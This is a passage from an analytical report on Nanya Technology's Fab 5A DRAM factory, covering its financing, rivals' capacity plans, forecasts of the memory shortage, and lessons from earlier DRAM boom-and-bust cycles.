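This is somewhat too high, because Nanya records profit before it collects the cash. Customers owe more as sales rise, and Nanya had paid almost none of its 2026 tax bill by the end of March. These two items could reduce the total by about NT$50 billion, so a reasonable estimate of the net cash balance is NT$250 billion to NT$300 billion.

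The board's ceiling leaves NT$276.9 billion for 2027 to 2029. Even if Nanya made no profit in those years, it could pay for nearly all of the first phase from money it had earned or raised by the end of 2026. The new shares account for NT$78.7 billion of that money. Without them, Nanya would depend on profits in 2027 or on loans.

Dividends could take up a large part of the cash. In January 2026 Nanya planned to pay out 45% to 55% of its 2025 profit and a smaller share of its 2026 profit, to keep cash for the expansion, according to Quartr. It then approved NT$4.65 billion for 2025, or 70% of that year's small profit. The 2026 dividend involves far more money. If net income for the year reaches about NT$251 billion, paying out half would cost NT$125 billion and paying out a fifth NT$50 billion. The NT$75 billion difference is almost as much as the four customers paid for their shares. Nanya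 would normally pay this dividend in 2027, the year of its heaviest spending.

Nanya is also moving US$2.1 billion (about NT$68 billion) into a wholly owned foreign subsidiary. SETN's *快訊／經濟部宣布 南亞科21億美元資金出海* reported that Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs approved the transfer on 29 September, and presented it alongside Taiwanese companies' investments in factories abroad. But the board said in August that the transfer was meant to reduce the effect of the exchange rate between the US and Taiwan dollars on Nanya's results.

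Such a transfer can steady the reported profit. If the parent company holds US dollars, exchange-rate changes raise or lower its profit every quarter. If the dollars are held by a subsidiary that keeps its books in US dollars, those changes generally go directly into shareholders' equity. The group still owns the money, so the transfer doesn't reduce what it can spend on Fab 5A.

### The packaging plant in Pingtung

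Nanya has also started a second project, in the Pingtung Science Park in southern Taiwan. By 3 December it had leased 18.6 hectares there and broken ground, according to 三立新聞網. The plant will do the wafer-to-wafer bonding for UltraWIO, Nanya's customised memory. The company also describes the site as a base for long-term DRAM research and production, so it may eventually be used for more than packaging.

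News reports disagree about the schedule. One 三立新聞網 article put mass production in the second half of 2028, but another it published the same day said equipment would be installed then. A third report said wafer bonding would begin at the end of 2028 and mentioned 2029 for the plant's completion. The last two reports are consistent with each other, so the 2028 date for mass production is probably a mistake.

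Lee's NT$480 billion figure covers only Fab 5A, and spending on Pingtung will be extra. In August the board also agreed to bid for an existing testing plant to add packaging and testing capacity, DIGITIMES reported. Fab 5A will need more of both because every extra wafer produces hundreds of chips to package and test.

### What Nanya can still slow down

Nanya can spend less than its spending ceiling. Contracts with builders and equipment suppliers make the plan hard to reverse, and Nanya is signing these in stages.

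| Part of the plan | State in early December 2026 | What stopping would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building and clean room | Under construction, for equipment from early 2027 | Most of the money already spent on it |
| Equipment for the first 30,000 wafers | Budget raised for advance payments | Possibly the deposits, and a place in the suppliers' queues |
| Expansion to 35,900 wafers | Within the ceiling | Probably little so far |
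| Expansion to 50,000 wafers | Beyond the ceiling | Little or nothing |
| Pingtung plant | Land leased, ground broken, building in stages | Rent and early construction work |

If Nanya uses its whole 2026 budget, it will have spent at most NT$69.7 billion, or about 15% of the cost of the finished factory, not counting earlier spending on the building. By the end of 2027, the share would be about 56%. Nanya will make its largest payments during 2027, when it can see whether DRAM prices are holding but cannot yet sell much from the new factory.

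Long delivery times reduce this freedom. If a machine takes a year to arrive, Nanya has to order it in early 2027 to use it in early 2028, and a fall in prices that summer would come too late to change the order. It could still ask for later delivery, and suppliers with long queues might agree because they could sell the machine to someone else. Suppliers would have less reason to agree in a general slump, when many chipmakers want to delay at once.

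Nanya has slowed its spending in a slump before. For most of the 2023–2024 downturn, it had little equipment for the planned factory, and in 2024 it spent NT$10 billion less than it had first budgeted. But it didn't then have a large cash pile or shareholders who had invested partly to secure a supply of memory.

Stopping halfway would also make the capacity Nanya did build more expensive. Suppose that the building and clean room cost NT$100 billion of the NT$480 billion, and that equipment costs NT$7.6 million per unit of capacity, meaning one wafer a month. At 50,000 wafers a month, the building and clean room add NT$2 million to the cost of each unit, for a total of NT$9.6 million. If Nanya stopped at 15,000 wafers a month, they would add NT$6.7 million, for a total of NT$14.3 million. Nanya would save more than half of its planned spending, but each unit of capacity would cost about 50%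 more.

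## What rival manufacturers' plans and forecasts show about future supply

Whether Nanya should finish its factory or stop halfway depends on the price of DRAM from 2028 onward, and that price depends mainly on what much larger companies build. Samsung spent 52.75 trillion won on its chip business between January and September 2026, as 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*. That is about US$39 billion, or US$4.4 billion a month, so Nanya's whole spending plan for 2027 equals roughly six weeks of Samsung's. (Samsung's figure includes its business of making processors and other logic chips for outside customers.)

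### Factories on the way

| Manufacturer and site | Spending | Capacity | Timing | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, P3 | Part of the 52.75 trillion won above | About 115,000 wafers a month | End of 2026 | Company priorities are HBM and server memory |
| SK Hynix, M15X | – | Full capacity | End of 2026 | HBM4 |
| SK Hynix, Yongin | Part of a much larger 2027 budget | – | Ramp-up in 2027 | – |
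| Micron, Tongluo | US$1.8 billion for the site | 300,000 square feet of clean room | Output from second half of 2027 | DRAM |
| Micron, United States | More than US$250 billion through 2035 | 40% of Micron's DRAM output | Long-term goal | DRAM |
| CXMT, several sites | At least US$4.4 billion raised from investors | Heading toward 350,000 wafers a month | – | Mainstream and server DRAM |
| Winbond, Kaohsiung | NT$42.1 billion in 2026, whole company | From 15,000 to 24,000 wafers a month | During 2026, more in 2027 | Specialty DRAM |
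| Nanya, Fab 5A | Up to NT$346.6 billion, 2026–2029 | 30,000 wafers a month in 2028, 35,900 in 2029 | First wafers in second half of 2027 | DDR5, DDR4, low-power DDR4 |

Samsung's P3 and SK Hynix's M15X should be running at these levels before Fab 5A opens. The P3 figure, reported by Tom's Hardware, is nearly four times the capacity of Fab 5A's first stage, but it is P3's total capacity, not an increase. SK Hynix is expanding M15X to make more HBM4, according to 杨 (2026) in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*.

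Micron's Tongluo site in Taiwan should start producing DRAM at about the same time as Fab 5A. Micron signed a letter of intent to buy the site from Powerchip (PSMC) in January 2026, according to *Micron’s $1.8 billion acquisition boosts Powerchip shares* (2026). Buying an existing factory should let Micron start production about two years after signing the letter, whereas Nanya announced Fab 5A in 2021. The deal may also strengthen a small competitor, because Micron agreed to help Powerchip improve its process for specialty DRAM, which is close to Nanya's business.

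Micron has also raised its spending plans. In March it expected to spend more than US$25 billion in the fiscal year ending around August 2026 and at least US$10 billion more the year after, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). That implied at least US$35 billion for fiscal 2027. By 1 October Micron expected to spend about US$25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, as 钛媒体's *美光科技：2027财年上半年资本支出约为250亿美元，下半年将更高* reported. The total would exceed US$50 billion, about eight times Nanya's plan for 2027. Most of the increase is for new buildings, which will add little memory before 2028.

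Micron's US$250 billion plan for the United States runs for nearly a decade (Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*), so much of its output will come after 2029. The Next Web also lists a US$9 billion Micron expansion in Hiroshima and a US$51 billion SK Hynix plant.

Winbond is much smaller but sells products more like Nanya's. Its figures in the table come from Borecraft's *Winbond’s specialty memory lines are sold out into 2027* (2026), a blog post compiled from press reports with AI assistance, so they are less reliable than the others. If they are right, Winbond is adding capacity for 9,000 wafers a month, nearly a third as much as the first stage of Fab 5A, and is adding it at least a year earlier.

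### How much memory arrives, and how much of it is HBM

SK Hynix expects the DRAM demand that suppliers can meet to grow by about 25% in 2027, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). In a shortage, this is in effect a forecast of supply, presumably measured in bits. Counterpoint estimated that shipments grew only about 4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so 25% growth would be a sharp acceleration.

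Nanya's 2.2% share of DRAM revenue suggests that doubling its capacity with Fab 5A would add only about 2% to world supply over several years. The industry might add around twelve times as much in 2027 alone.

HBM will take a good part of the industry's new factory space. If it already uses about 23% of wafers, as estimated earlier, a 43% rise in HBM output would use up a 10% increase in the industry's wafers (10 ÷ 23 ≈ 0.43), leaving none of the added wafers for other memory. Micron (2026) said on its June results call that each new generation of HBM displaces more ordinary memory than the one before.

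The outlook for ordinary memory is better when measured in bits. If total output grows by 25% in 2027 and HBM output by 60%, then for every 100 bits the industry made in 2026, HBM would rise from 9 bits to 14.4 and all other memory from 91 to 110.6, an increase of 22%. But this would require many more bits from each wafer, and SK Hynix says finer processes are making such gains harder. The supply of ordinary memory will probably grow in 2027, but perhaps by much less than 22%.

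Most of this memory will not be DDR4. SK Hynix plans to sell more DDR5 and low-power DDR5 for servers. Samsung intends to raise the share of HBM, server DRAM and server SSDs in its sales, as 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*. More DDR5 supply could still hurt Nanya indirectly, because if DDR5 becomes much cheaper than DDR4, customers will have more reason to redesign their products to use it. Nanya will also make DDR5 at Fab 5A, in direct competition with the large manufacturers.

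Nanya may still be able to affect the price of DDR4 because it supplies a growing share of the market as the three large makers leave. If Fab 5A doubled its DDR4 output while Winbond was also expanding, the two companies could push down the price of their own products even if Korean and Chinese makers added no supply.

### Why announced capacity is a poor guide to supply

The manufacturers are competing for many of the same builders and machines. In June, Micron blamed slow supply growth on long construction times, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, permits and inadequate energy infrastructure. If every company needs more electricians and equipment in 2027, some of the factories will be late, so the announced plans together overstate how much memory will arrive by 2029. Fab 5A is already about three years behind its first schedule.

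SK Hynix is trying to keep its expansion flexible. It told investors that it would finish the outer shells of its Yongin and M17 plants early, open the clean rooms in stages and bring in equipment according to demand, as 권 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "수요 예상 못 미치면 투자·생산계획 탄력 조정"*. The company also looks at both customers' plans and whether they can raise the money for them.

This policy reduces the risk of a glut, provided that SK Hynix judges demand correctly. It will also let the company add capacity much faster in 2028 or 2029 than it could in 2026, because the buildings will already be standing. If demand surges again, the shortage might then be shorter, giving Nanya less time to earn very high margins.

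SK Hynix argues that more investment and more factories do not increase supply proportionally. This is partly right, because HBM and more complicated processes use up capacity, but SK Hynix also has an interest in reassuring investors who worry about a glut. Its own forecast of 25% growth in 2027 still implies much more memory.

Demand could change faster than manufacturers can adjust these factories. SK Hynix assumes that the large cloud companies will increase their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, while TrendForce's August forecast was 50%. If the cloud companies spent no more than in 2026, they could cut memory orders within a quarter or two, but most of the machines that memory makers had ordered for 2027 would still arrive.

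### Competition from China

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker, is already several times Nanya's size. Lin (2026), in *Research Insight*, put its share of the DRAM market at 7.67% in July 2026. TrendForce ranked Nanya fourth in the first quarter with 1.6%, so its ranking seems to leave CXMT out. In TrendForce's third-quarter figures, suppliers outside the published ranking earned about US$18.8 billion, or 9.8% of the total, most of it probably CXMT's.

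CXMT is heading toward a capacity of 350,000 wafers a month, according to Li (2026, *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*). Citrini Research put its output at 720,000 wafers, up from 40,000 a few years ago (TechSpot, 2026, *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers*). That is probably a quarterly figure, equal to 240,000 a month, since a monthly output of 720,000 would be about double the capacity CXMT is building toward. If so, CXMT still has 110,000 wafers a month to add, nearly four times the capacity of Fab 5A's first stage.

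A lack of money may slow CXMT's expansion. At Fab 5A's cost of US$330,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, capacity for 110,000 wafers a month would cost about US$36 billion. CXMT may build more cheaply, but its share sale in July raised far less, either US$4.4 billion according to Lin or 57.9 billion yuan (roughly US$8 billion) according to TechNews. In August, the company was in early talks about funding a second Beijing plant, according to *China's CXMT Eyes Second Beijing Fab To Fight Memory Shortage* (Leong, 2026).

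CXMT aims to hold 30% of the DRAM market by 2030, according to *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026). That is almost four times the share Lin gives. If the market grew by 25% a year, CXMT would need nearly ten times its 2026 output to reach the target. The target shows CXMT's ambition, but Nanya should not assume in its factory planning that CXMT will meet it.

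Shilov says the main obstacle is access to advanced chipmaking tools. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of equipment to Chinese factories making DRAM at about 18 nanometres or below, and Dutch export rules have kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China. Li (2026) reports in *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* that CXMT is testing Chinese-made tools but will need time to get good yields from them. TechNews reported a similar view from people in the industry, who said CXMT's effect on the market would depend on construction, yields and final demand, though a Taiwanese memory maker has an obvious interest in saying so.

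These restrictions protect Nanya less than they protect Samsung, because manufacturers can make DDR4 with older equipment. If CXMT could not get the tools for newer memory, it might have a reason to make DDR4, especially while DDR4 sells for more per bit than DDR5. For now, CXMT is moving toward mainstream products and server memory. That makes a large increase in Chinese DDR4 supply less likely, but CXMT could return to DDR4 more easily than a company that had scrapped its old production lines.

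Nanya is also protected because customers have to approve a new supplier. A maker of network equipment may take months to test new memory, and American companies have political reasons to avoid CXMT. A US law passed in December 2022 is due to restrict federal agencies from buying electronics that contain CXMT chips from December 2027. Cisco, for example, would risk losing government sales if it used CXMT memory in its switches.

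CXMT can lower the price Cisco pays without selling to Cisco. If a Chinese phone maker buys 100 million gigabytes from CXMT instead of Samsung, Samsung has that much more to sell elsewhere, or can use the factory space for something else. Customer approval can help Nanya keep its buyers, but Chinese supply still affects the world price. Even if CXMT never wins a Nanya customer, this makes it the most serious competitive threat to Fab 5A.

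### How long forecasters expect the shortage to last

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanya | March 2026 | Tightest supply through the first half of 2027, shortage into 2028 | Management's view of the market |
| Micron | June 2026 | Tight beyond 2027, with supply improving gradually in 2028 | AI demand and building times |
| CXMT | September 2026 | Tight through the second half of 2026 | AI demand |
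| Micron | 30 September 2026 | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026, no end in sight | Customer demand and planned clean rooms |
| SK Hynix | 28 October 2026 | Shortage through 2030 | Harder processes and building times |
| Samsung | 29 October 2026 | Worse shortage in 2027, lasting into 2028 | AI investment |
| TrendForce | Autumn 2026 | Contract prices up 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 | Prices collected from the trade |
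| GF Securities | Autumn 2026 | Contract prices up 6% that quarter and not falling during 2027 | Price model, revised after TrendForce saw weaker demand |

Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reported the longest forecast in the table, which extends to 2030. Samsung's forecast for 2028 is from 东方财富网, and Li reported CXMT's. Micron's September forecast may cover less time than it appears to, because 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会*, quotes the company as referring to fiscal years, and its fiscal 2028 should end around the beginning of September 2028. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) gives the period only as "2027 and 2028".

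All the manufacturers benefit if customers expect a long shortage, because worried buyers sign longer contracts and pay deposits. By the end of September, Micron had signed 26 multi-year agreements, backed by US$32 billion in financial commitments from customers, mostly cash deposits. Customers had also committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output. These commitments give Micron better information about demand than outside analysts have, but customers made many of them because they expected a long shortage.

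SK Hynix has signed agreements covering just over half its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Its claim to have "effectively sold out" through 2029 also depends on deals still under negotiation. When asked about HBM, the company said customers want more than twice what it can supply. That figure may include double orders, and it doesn't show how strong demand for DDR4 is.

Micron's contracts may make a downturn harder for Nanya. Micron's customers have to pay for the agreed volumes even if they don't need them, and its largest agreements set a minimum price as well as a maximum. SK Hynix also uses price ranges and deposits. A company that needs less memory in 2029 will therefore first try to cut purchases from suppliers with weaker contracts, and some of Nanya's contracts last only three months.

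The forecasts have also moved with the market. In December 2025, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026. By June 2026 he expected it to stay tight beyond 2027, and by September he could see no end to it. Demand grew in the meantime, so he may have been right to revise his forecast each time. But a forecast that keeps moving a year or two ahead as prices rise may mostly reflect current conditions, and it could shorten just as quickly.

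TrendForce and GF Securities do not depend on memory sales, although both sell research or investment services to people who follow the industry. They are more cautious than the manufacturers, but they forecast slower price increases rather than a collapse. Their forecasts are not independent, since GF revised its figures after TrendForce did.

The Next Web gives the clearest warning of a glut, arguing that if every manufacturer expands at once, new factories could open just as the shortage ends and the debts taken on to build them come due. The debt risk applies less to Nanya, which should be able to pay for most of Fab 5A's first phase in cash. The timing is still a problem, because while Fab 5A is increasing its output, Micron is putting up buildings for 2028 and later, SK Hynix will have factory shells ready for equipment, and CXMT is still expanding.

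In October Lee still described the current market as severely undersupplied, according to Focus Taiwan. In March he had forecast that the worst of the shortage would be over by the middle of 2027, before Fab 5A processes its first wafer. The factory would reach 30,000 wafers a month in 2028, possibly the last year of the shortage. Even if SK Hynix's forecast for 2030 is right, the shortage would last only about two years after the factory's first stage is complete.

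## What economic theory and earlier DRAM cycles show

DRAM makers also responded to a shortage in 2006 by building factories. Prices collapsed within two years, and by March 2009 Nanya was running its most modern factory at 40% of capacity. Economists can explain fairly well why an expansion like that goes too far, but they are much less able to predict when prices will fall.

### Why shortages turn into gluts

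A new DRAM factory takes two years or more to build and start up, so supply responds slowly to a high price. In the meantime the price stays high, and every manufacturer has the same reason to expand without knowing exactly how much its rivals will expand.

Once the factories are open, their owners have little reason to stop production, even at a loss. Suppose a chip costs $2 in materials, power and wages and another $3 in depreciation. If the price drops to $3, the manufacturer loses $2 on each chip it sells, but it would lose $3 by not making the chip. Between 1997 and 2001, a period that included a deep slump, plants making chips close to the technological frontier typically ran at 90% to 97% of capacity, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004).

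Manufacturers of standard memory also find it hard to keep customers at a higher price than their rivals charge. The analyst Jim Handy compares memory to wheat or corn, which buyers choose by price and not by where it was grown, in Asia Business Daily's *[Tech Talk] Why Does the 'Bandochae Boritgogae' Occur?*

### A cobweb model with numbers

Economists call this pattern a cobweb, after the shape that price and quantity trace on a graph. The classic example is the hog cycle. When pork is expensive, farmers breed more pigs. The pigs reach the market together, the price drops, and farmers cut their herds until pork is scarce again. *A simple guide to semiconductor memory boom-bust cycles* (Kerekes, 2016) compares the memory business to this cycle.

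In a simple version for memory, the market needs 100 units of capacity, and the price at that level is $10. The price rises by $0.50 for each missing unit and falls by $0.50 for each surplus unit. Demand has just jumped, leaving the industry with only 90 units, so the price is $15. Every year, manufacturers order one unit of capacity for each dollar the price is above $10, or decide to close one for each dollar it is below. Both decisions take effect after a fixed delay. In the last column, manufacturers order or close two units per dollar.

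| Year | Price, one-year delay | Price, two-year delay | Price, three-year delay | Price, two-year delay, double response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 2 | $12.50 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 3 | $11.25 | $12.50 | $15.00 | $10.00 |
| 4 | $10.63 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $5.00 |
| 5 | $10.31 | $8.75 | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| 6 | $10.16 | $8.75 | $7.50 | $10.00 |
| 7 | $10.08 | $9.38 | $6.25 | $15.00 |
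| 8 | $10.04 | $10.00 | $6.25 | $15.00 |

With a one-year delay, the price falls smoothly back to $10. With a three-year delay, it stays at $15 for three years, while manufacturers order five units a year. They order another 2.5 units in the fourth year, when the price is still $12.50. The market was 10 units short but gets 17.5, so the price falls to $6.25.

A stronger response has a similar effect. When manufacturers order two units for each dollar, the price keeps swinging between $15 and $5. If they also have to wait three years, the swings grow until the price reaches zero. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes a similar threshold in a more elaborate model of business cycles. Once the investment response exceeds a critical strength, the market no longer settles and the swings continue indefinitely, even without an outside shock.

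The manufacturers in the small model go wrong because they ignore capacity that is already on order. Real manufacturers think further ahead. *Testing Dynamic Oligopolistic Interaction* used company-level data on five generations of DRAM and found that manufacturers consider how their output today will affect their rivals' output later. But foresight can also lead a company to produce more, because experience in making a chip lowers its cost. The model also understates slumps, since manufacturers close factories more slowly than they open them.

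### How long chip cycles have lasted

*Cyclical Dynamics in Three Industries* (Tan and Mathews, 2007) measures the cycle in worldwide chip sales from 1976 to 2006. It removes inflation, seasonal patterns and long-term growth from the quarterly figures, then dates the peaks and troughs in what remains. Upturns lasted 10 quarters on average and downturns 9.4, so a full cycle took just under five years. (The 10-quarter average corrects the paper's figure of 13, because its table swaps the length and size of one upturn.) In the paper's statistical model, capacity and the state of the world economy were among the strongest possible causes of the cycle.

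Nanya's prices began to rise in June 2025. If this upturn lasts as long as the average one in the study, it will end around the end of 2027. The six upturns lasted from 6 to 13 quarters, which would put the end between late 2026 and the third quarter of 2028. Fab 5A's first wafers are due in the second half of 2027, close to the middle of that range. This is a rough guide at best, because the study covered all chips, not just DRAM.

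Falling prices may also be a late sign of a downturn. Tan (2011), in *Cyclical industrial dynamics in the global IT sector*, found that in the chip industry the share of capacity in use changed first, then sales, and then prices. By the time contract prices fall, Nanya could already have paid for much of its equipment.

### The building race of 2006 to 2008

The 2006 boom resembled the present one in several ways. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Jeho Lee, 2015) reconstructs it from weekly market reports and press coverage. The paper is a case study of one cycle, with no statistical test, but it shows what manufacturers were thinking.

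PC sales were stronger than PC makers had forecast, and Samsung had moved some DRAM production to NAND flash, much as the large makers have recently shifted production to HBM. Manufacturers also expected Microsoft's new operating system, Windows Vista, to at least double the memory in each PC. In the last quarter of 2006, Nanya had an operating margin of 28%, close to Samsung's 31%.

The manufacturers spent their profits on new factories and borrowed more. Taiwan's financial sector provided the island's DRAM makers with about US$25 billion. Then Windows Vista did little to raise demand, and by April 2007 contract prices had fallen close to the cash cost of production.

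Most manufacturers kept building anyway. Each hoped larger factories and newer processes would push its costs below its rivals'. Expanding made sense for any one company, but it added to the glut when they all did it. During 2008, the price of one common chip fell from a high of $2.29 to $0.58.

The financially weaker companies had to cut production first. In March 2009, Micron was using all of its 12-inch capacity and Samsung 89%, while Nanya was using 40%, Powerchip 23% and another Taiwanese maker, ProMOS, 15%. The industry had lost about US$10 billion in nearly seven quarters, and Taiwanese companies accounted for 42% of that.

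### Nanya's losses before 2013

Nanya went through a smaller version of this cycle when it built a factory in 2000 and memory prices then fell by more than 90% in a year. The Taipei Times (2001) reported that in August 2001 Nanya expected to lose NT$5.8 billion that year, after earlier forecasting a profit of NT$2.3 billion.

The slump that began in 2007 nearly destroyed Nanya. In January 2009 the company was preparing to apply for government bailout money, according to DIGITIMES. In April its parent group planned to buy new shares, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Nanya Technology*. Four Formosa companies also agreed to put in NT$29.6 billion to keep it listed, according to *Formosa Plastics bails out DRAM subsidiaries*.

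Nanya lost NT$36.04 billion in 2012, Lien reported in *Nanya, Inotera post combined losses of over NT$51 billion in 2012*. That October, its book value (assets minus debts) was NT$0.12 a share, according to the Taipei Times.

Nanya survived partly by retreating from standard DRAM. In September 2012 its new president, Charles Kao, said that it could not compete with Samsung and Hynix in that market because it supplied only 5% of world demand (Liu, 2012, *Nanya Technology Exits Commodity DRAM for Niche Memories*). Its share is smaller now, but it plans to return to standard DRAM by making DDR5 at Fab 5A.

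At the end of 2013, Nanya had accumulated losses of NT$233.08 billion. It decided to cancel nine of every ten shares, which removed most of those losses from its books but raised no money. Pei-Ing Lee, then the company's spokesman, said Nanya aimed to clear the remaining NT$17.43 billion within two years, the Taipei Times reported. Its 2014 profit of NT$28.2 billion exceeded that amount.

Nanya's profits from 2014 to 2025 totaled NT$197.7 billion, less than its accumulated losses. By this measure, it did not earn back those losses until the second quarter of 2026. The comparison is inexact because accumulated losses can include other items, such as the discount when a company sells shares below face value.

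### Profits and cash since 2013

The figures through 2025 are from Nanya Technology's slides, and the 2026 profit is from IT之家's *南亚科技 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 1638.79 亿新台币* (2026). Negative net cash means the company had more debt than cash.

| Year | Net income (NT$ billion) | Net cash at end of period (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8.1 | −71.3 |
| 2014 | 28.2 | −48.6 |
| 2015 | 17.1 | −41.7 |
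| 2016 | 23.7 | −26.6 |
| 2017 | 40.3 | 30.5 |
| 2018 | 39.4 | 57.4 |
| 2019 | 9.8 | 44.1 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 51.7 |
| 2021 | 22.8 | 80.7 |
| 2022 | 14.6 | 73.6 |
| 2023 | −7.4 | 47.6 |
| 2024 | −5.1 | 36.6 |
| 2025 | 6.6 | 38.8 |
| January–September 2026 | 163.9 | 198.4 (end of June) |

Nanya made almost 40% of its profit from 2013 to 2025 in just two years, 2017 and 2018. Profit then fell by 75% in 2019. The next boom was weaker, with a profit of NT$22.8 billion in 2021, and in 2023 Nanya was losing money.

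Nanya announced its new factory during that weaker boom, at a cost of about 13 times the company's profit that year. If production had started in 2024, as first planned, the factory's depreciation would have added to that year's loss.

The slump also used up more cash than Nanya's losses suggest. From the start of 2022 to the end of 2024, the company made a combined profit of NT$2.1 billion, but its net cash fell by NT$44.1 billion. Most of that presumably went to equipment, unsold memory and dividends.

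Nanya's profit for the first nine months of 2026 was about four times its profit in the best earlier year in the table, and 80% of its total profit for the previous thirteen years. Profit from that earlier year would have paid for only a fifth of the capital spending it plans for 2027.

### Is this boom different?

Micron has told investors that AI has "structurally transformed" the memory industry, according to Kiplinger's *Investors Grapple with an Extraordinary Memory Chip Boom*. But Morningstar analyst William Kerwin expects the cycle to continue, and says investors should ask when it will peak and how far it will fall.

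The case for a lasting change starts with AI demand, which is more solid than the hopes for Vista in 2006 because customers are already paying for the memory. But a real increase in demand has not prevented gluts before. Windows 95 increased memory sales, yet the chip upturn of the 1990s peaked in the third quarter of 1995, the same quarter Microsoft released Windows 95. The downturn that followed lasted three years by Tan and Mathews's dating.

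The cloud boom that peaked in 2018 is a more recent comparison. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI* projects an average DRAM price approaching $2 a gigabit by 2027, compared with $1 at the 2018 peak, and predicts that fierce competition will keep cloud companies spending. Cloud companies also stayed in business after 2018, but Nanya's profit still fell by three-quarters in a year.

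A second argument, that three companies can avoid overbuilding more easily than twenty, has been made before, and Nanya's results in 2019, 2023 and 2024 show that the DRAM cycle continued anyway. Jeho Lee predicted in 2015 that the cycle would eventually vanish as the industry became more concentrated, and Dieseldorff, of the industry association SEMI, wrote that having fewer suppliers had stabilised DRAM investment.

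Even three companies may not keep their capital spending aligned. According to SemiAnalysis' *Samsung backstabs the DRAM cartel*, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron raised and lowered theirs together for about seven years, until Samsung diverged from the other two.

Lee's prediction also depended on newcomers staying out, and he noted that none had entered the industry between 2000 and 2014. They were kept away by the cost of an efficient chip factory, which rose from US$4 million in 1971 to US$3 billion by 2004. But the Chinese government was willing to help pay, and its "Big Fund" has invested around US$50 billion in chipmaking since 2014, mostly in manufacturing capacity, according to Zhuo and Tiew in *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*. China's CXMT is now a large DRAM maker, and Money Today (2026) warned in August that CXMT and Nanya could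 use their boom profits to cause another glut.

Concentration may have made slumps milder, though. Nanya lost NT$12.5 billion in 2023 and 2024 combined, about a third of what it lost in 2012. Its move into specialised memory probably helped too.

The customers' contracts and share purchases are the newest part of the argument. According to *Nanya Q3 2025 Earnings*, DRAM buyers had no history of signing long-term contracts that required them to pay even if they did not take the chips. Earlier slumps therefore did not test such contracts directly.

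The closest precedent in Nanya's own history is discouraging. Nanya and the German manufacturer Qimonda set up a joint venture, Inotera, which reserved half its output for Qimonda. Qimonda filed for bankruptcy in January 2009, and two months later Inotera was using 42% of its capacity. Around the same time, Hynix stopped buying chips from its partner ProMOS because it was struggling to fill its own factories.

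Nanya's new partners are in a better position than Qimonda was. They need DRAM for their own products, whereas Qimonda sold DRAM and needed less of it from partners once the market collapsed. Nanya also keeps the money the new partners paid for their shares, even if their orders fall.

The clearest difference from 2008 is that Nanya now has far more cash than debt. Lee argues that the combination of two risks, high fixed costs and heavy borrowing, brought down the weaker companies. Nanya still has high fixed costs, and Fab 5A will add to them, but a similar slump would threaten the return on the factory more than the survival of the company.

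Nanya's rivals have also earned large profits, which could make a glut last longer. In 2009, companies that ran out of money cut production or went bankrupt, which reduced supply. Companies that still have cash during a new glut would not be forced to cut production.

### What it costs not to build

Manufacturers have also lost by investing too little. *Cyclical industrial dynamics* (Tan and Mathews, 2010) found that the chip industry as a whole invests most in good times, but companies that invested during slumps did better in the following cycle. Lee gives examples from DRAM. American manufacturers cut investment in the downturns of the 1970s and lost their lead to Japanese companies that kept investing, and Samsung later overtook the Japanese in the same way.

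The present shortage partly follows from spending cuts in the last slump. SK Hynix planned to halve its capital spending in 2023, from 19 trillion won in 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Future is Memory*. Memory makers' combined spending fell below what they needed to maintain existing capacity, according to SemiWiki.

Nanya made the same mistake as late as October 2025, when it cut its spending plan for the year from NT$19.6 billion to NT$16 billion just after a quarter in which its prices had risen by about 40%.

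The delay to Fab 5A protected Nanya in a bad 2024 but cost it a great deal of profit in 2026. *Nanya Q3 2025 Earnings* estimates that the company processes about 53,000 wafers a month. Nanya made NT$231.7 billion of gross profit between July 2025 and September 2026, or about NT$4.4 million for each wafer of monthly capacity. Fab 5A's estimated cost is NT$10.7 million per wafer of monthly capacity, so a factory ready in July 2025 would have earned back about two-fifths of its cost in those five quarters. This rough calculation leaves out the new factory's depreciation and assumes that the extra memory would not have lowered prices.

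But these examples support investing in slumps, and Nanya plans to spend the most in 2027, after DRAM prices have risen for a year and a half and while equipment suppliers are raising their own prices. The companies that invested in past slumps may also have been stronger to begin with, so timing may not fully explain their later success.

### Too few cycles to date the next fall

The thirty years that Tan and Mathews studied contain only six upturns and five complete downturns. Nanya has had four booms since it listed its shares in 2000, including the present one but not the one already ending that year. It sold different products to different customers in each boom, and it did not have large customers as shareholders in any of the earlier ones.

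Past cycles are good evidence that DRAM prices will eventually fall a long way, but they cannot show whether that will happen in 2027 or 2030. At the prices and margins of the third quarter of 2026, Fab 5A, once full, would earn back its cost in about 15 months. If prices fall before it is full, earning it back could take many years.
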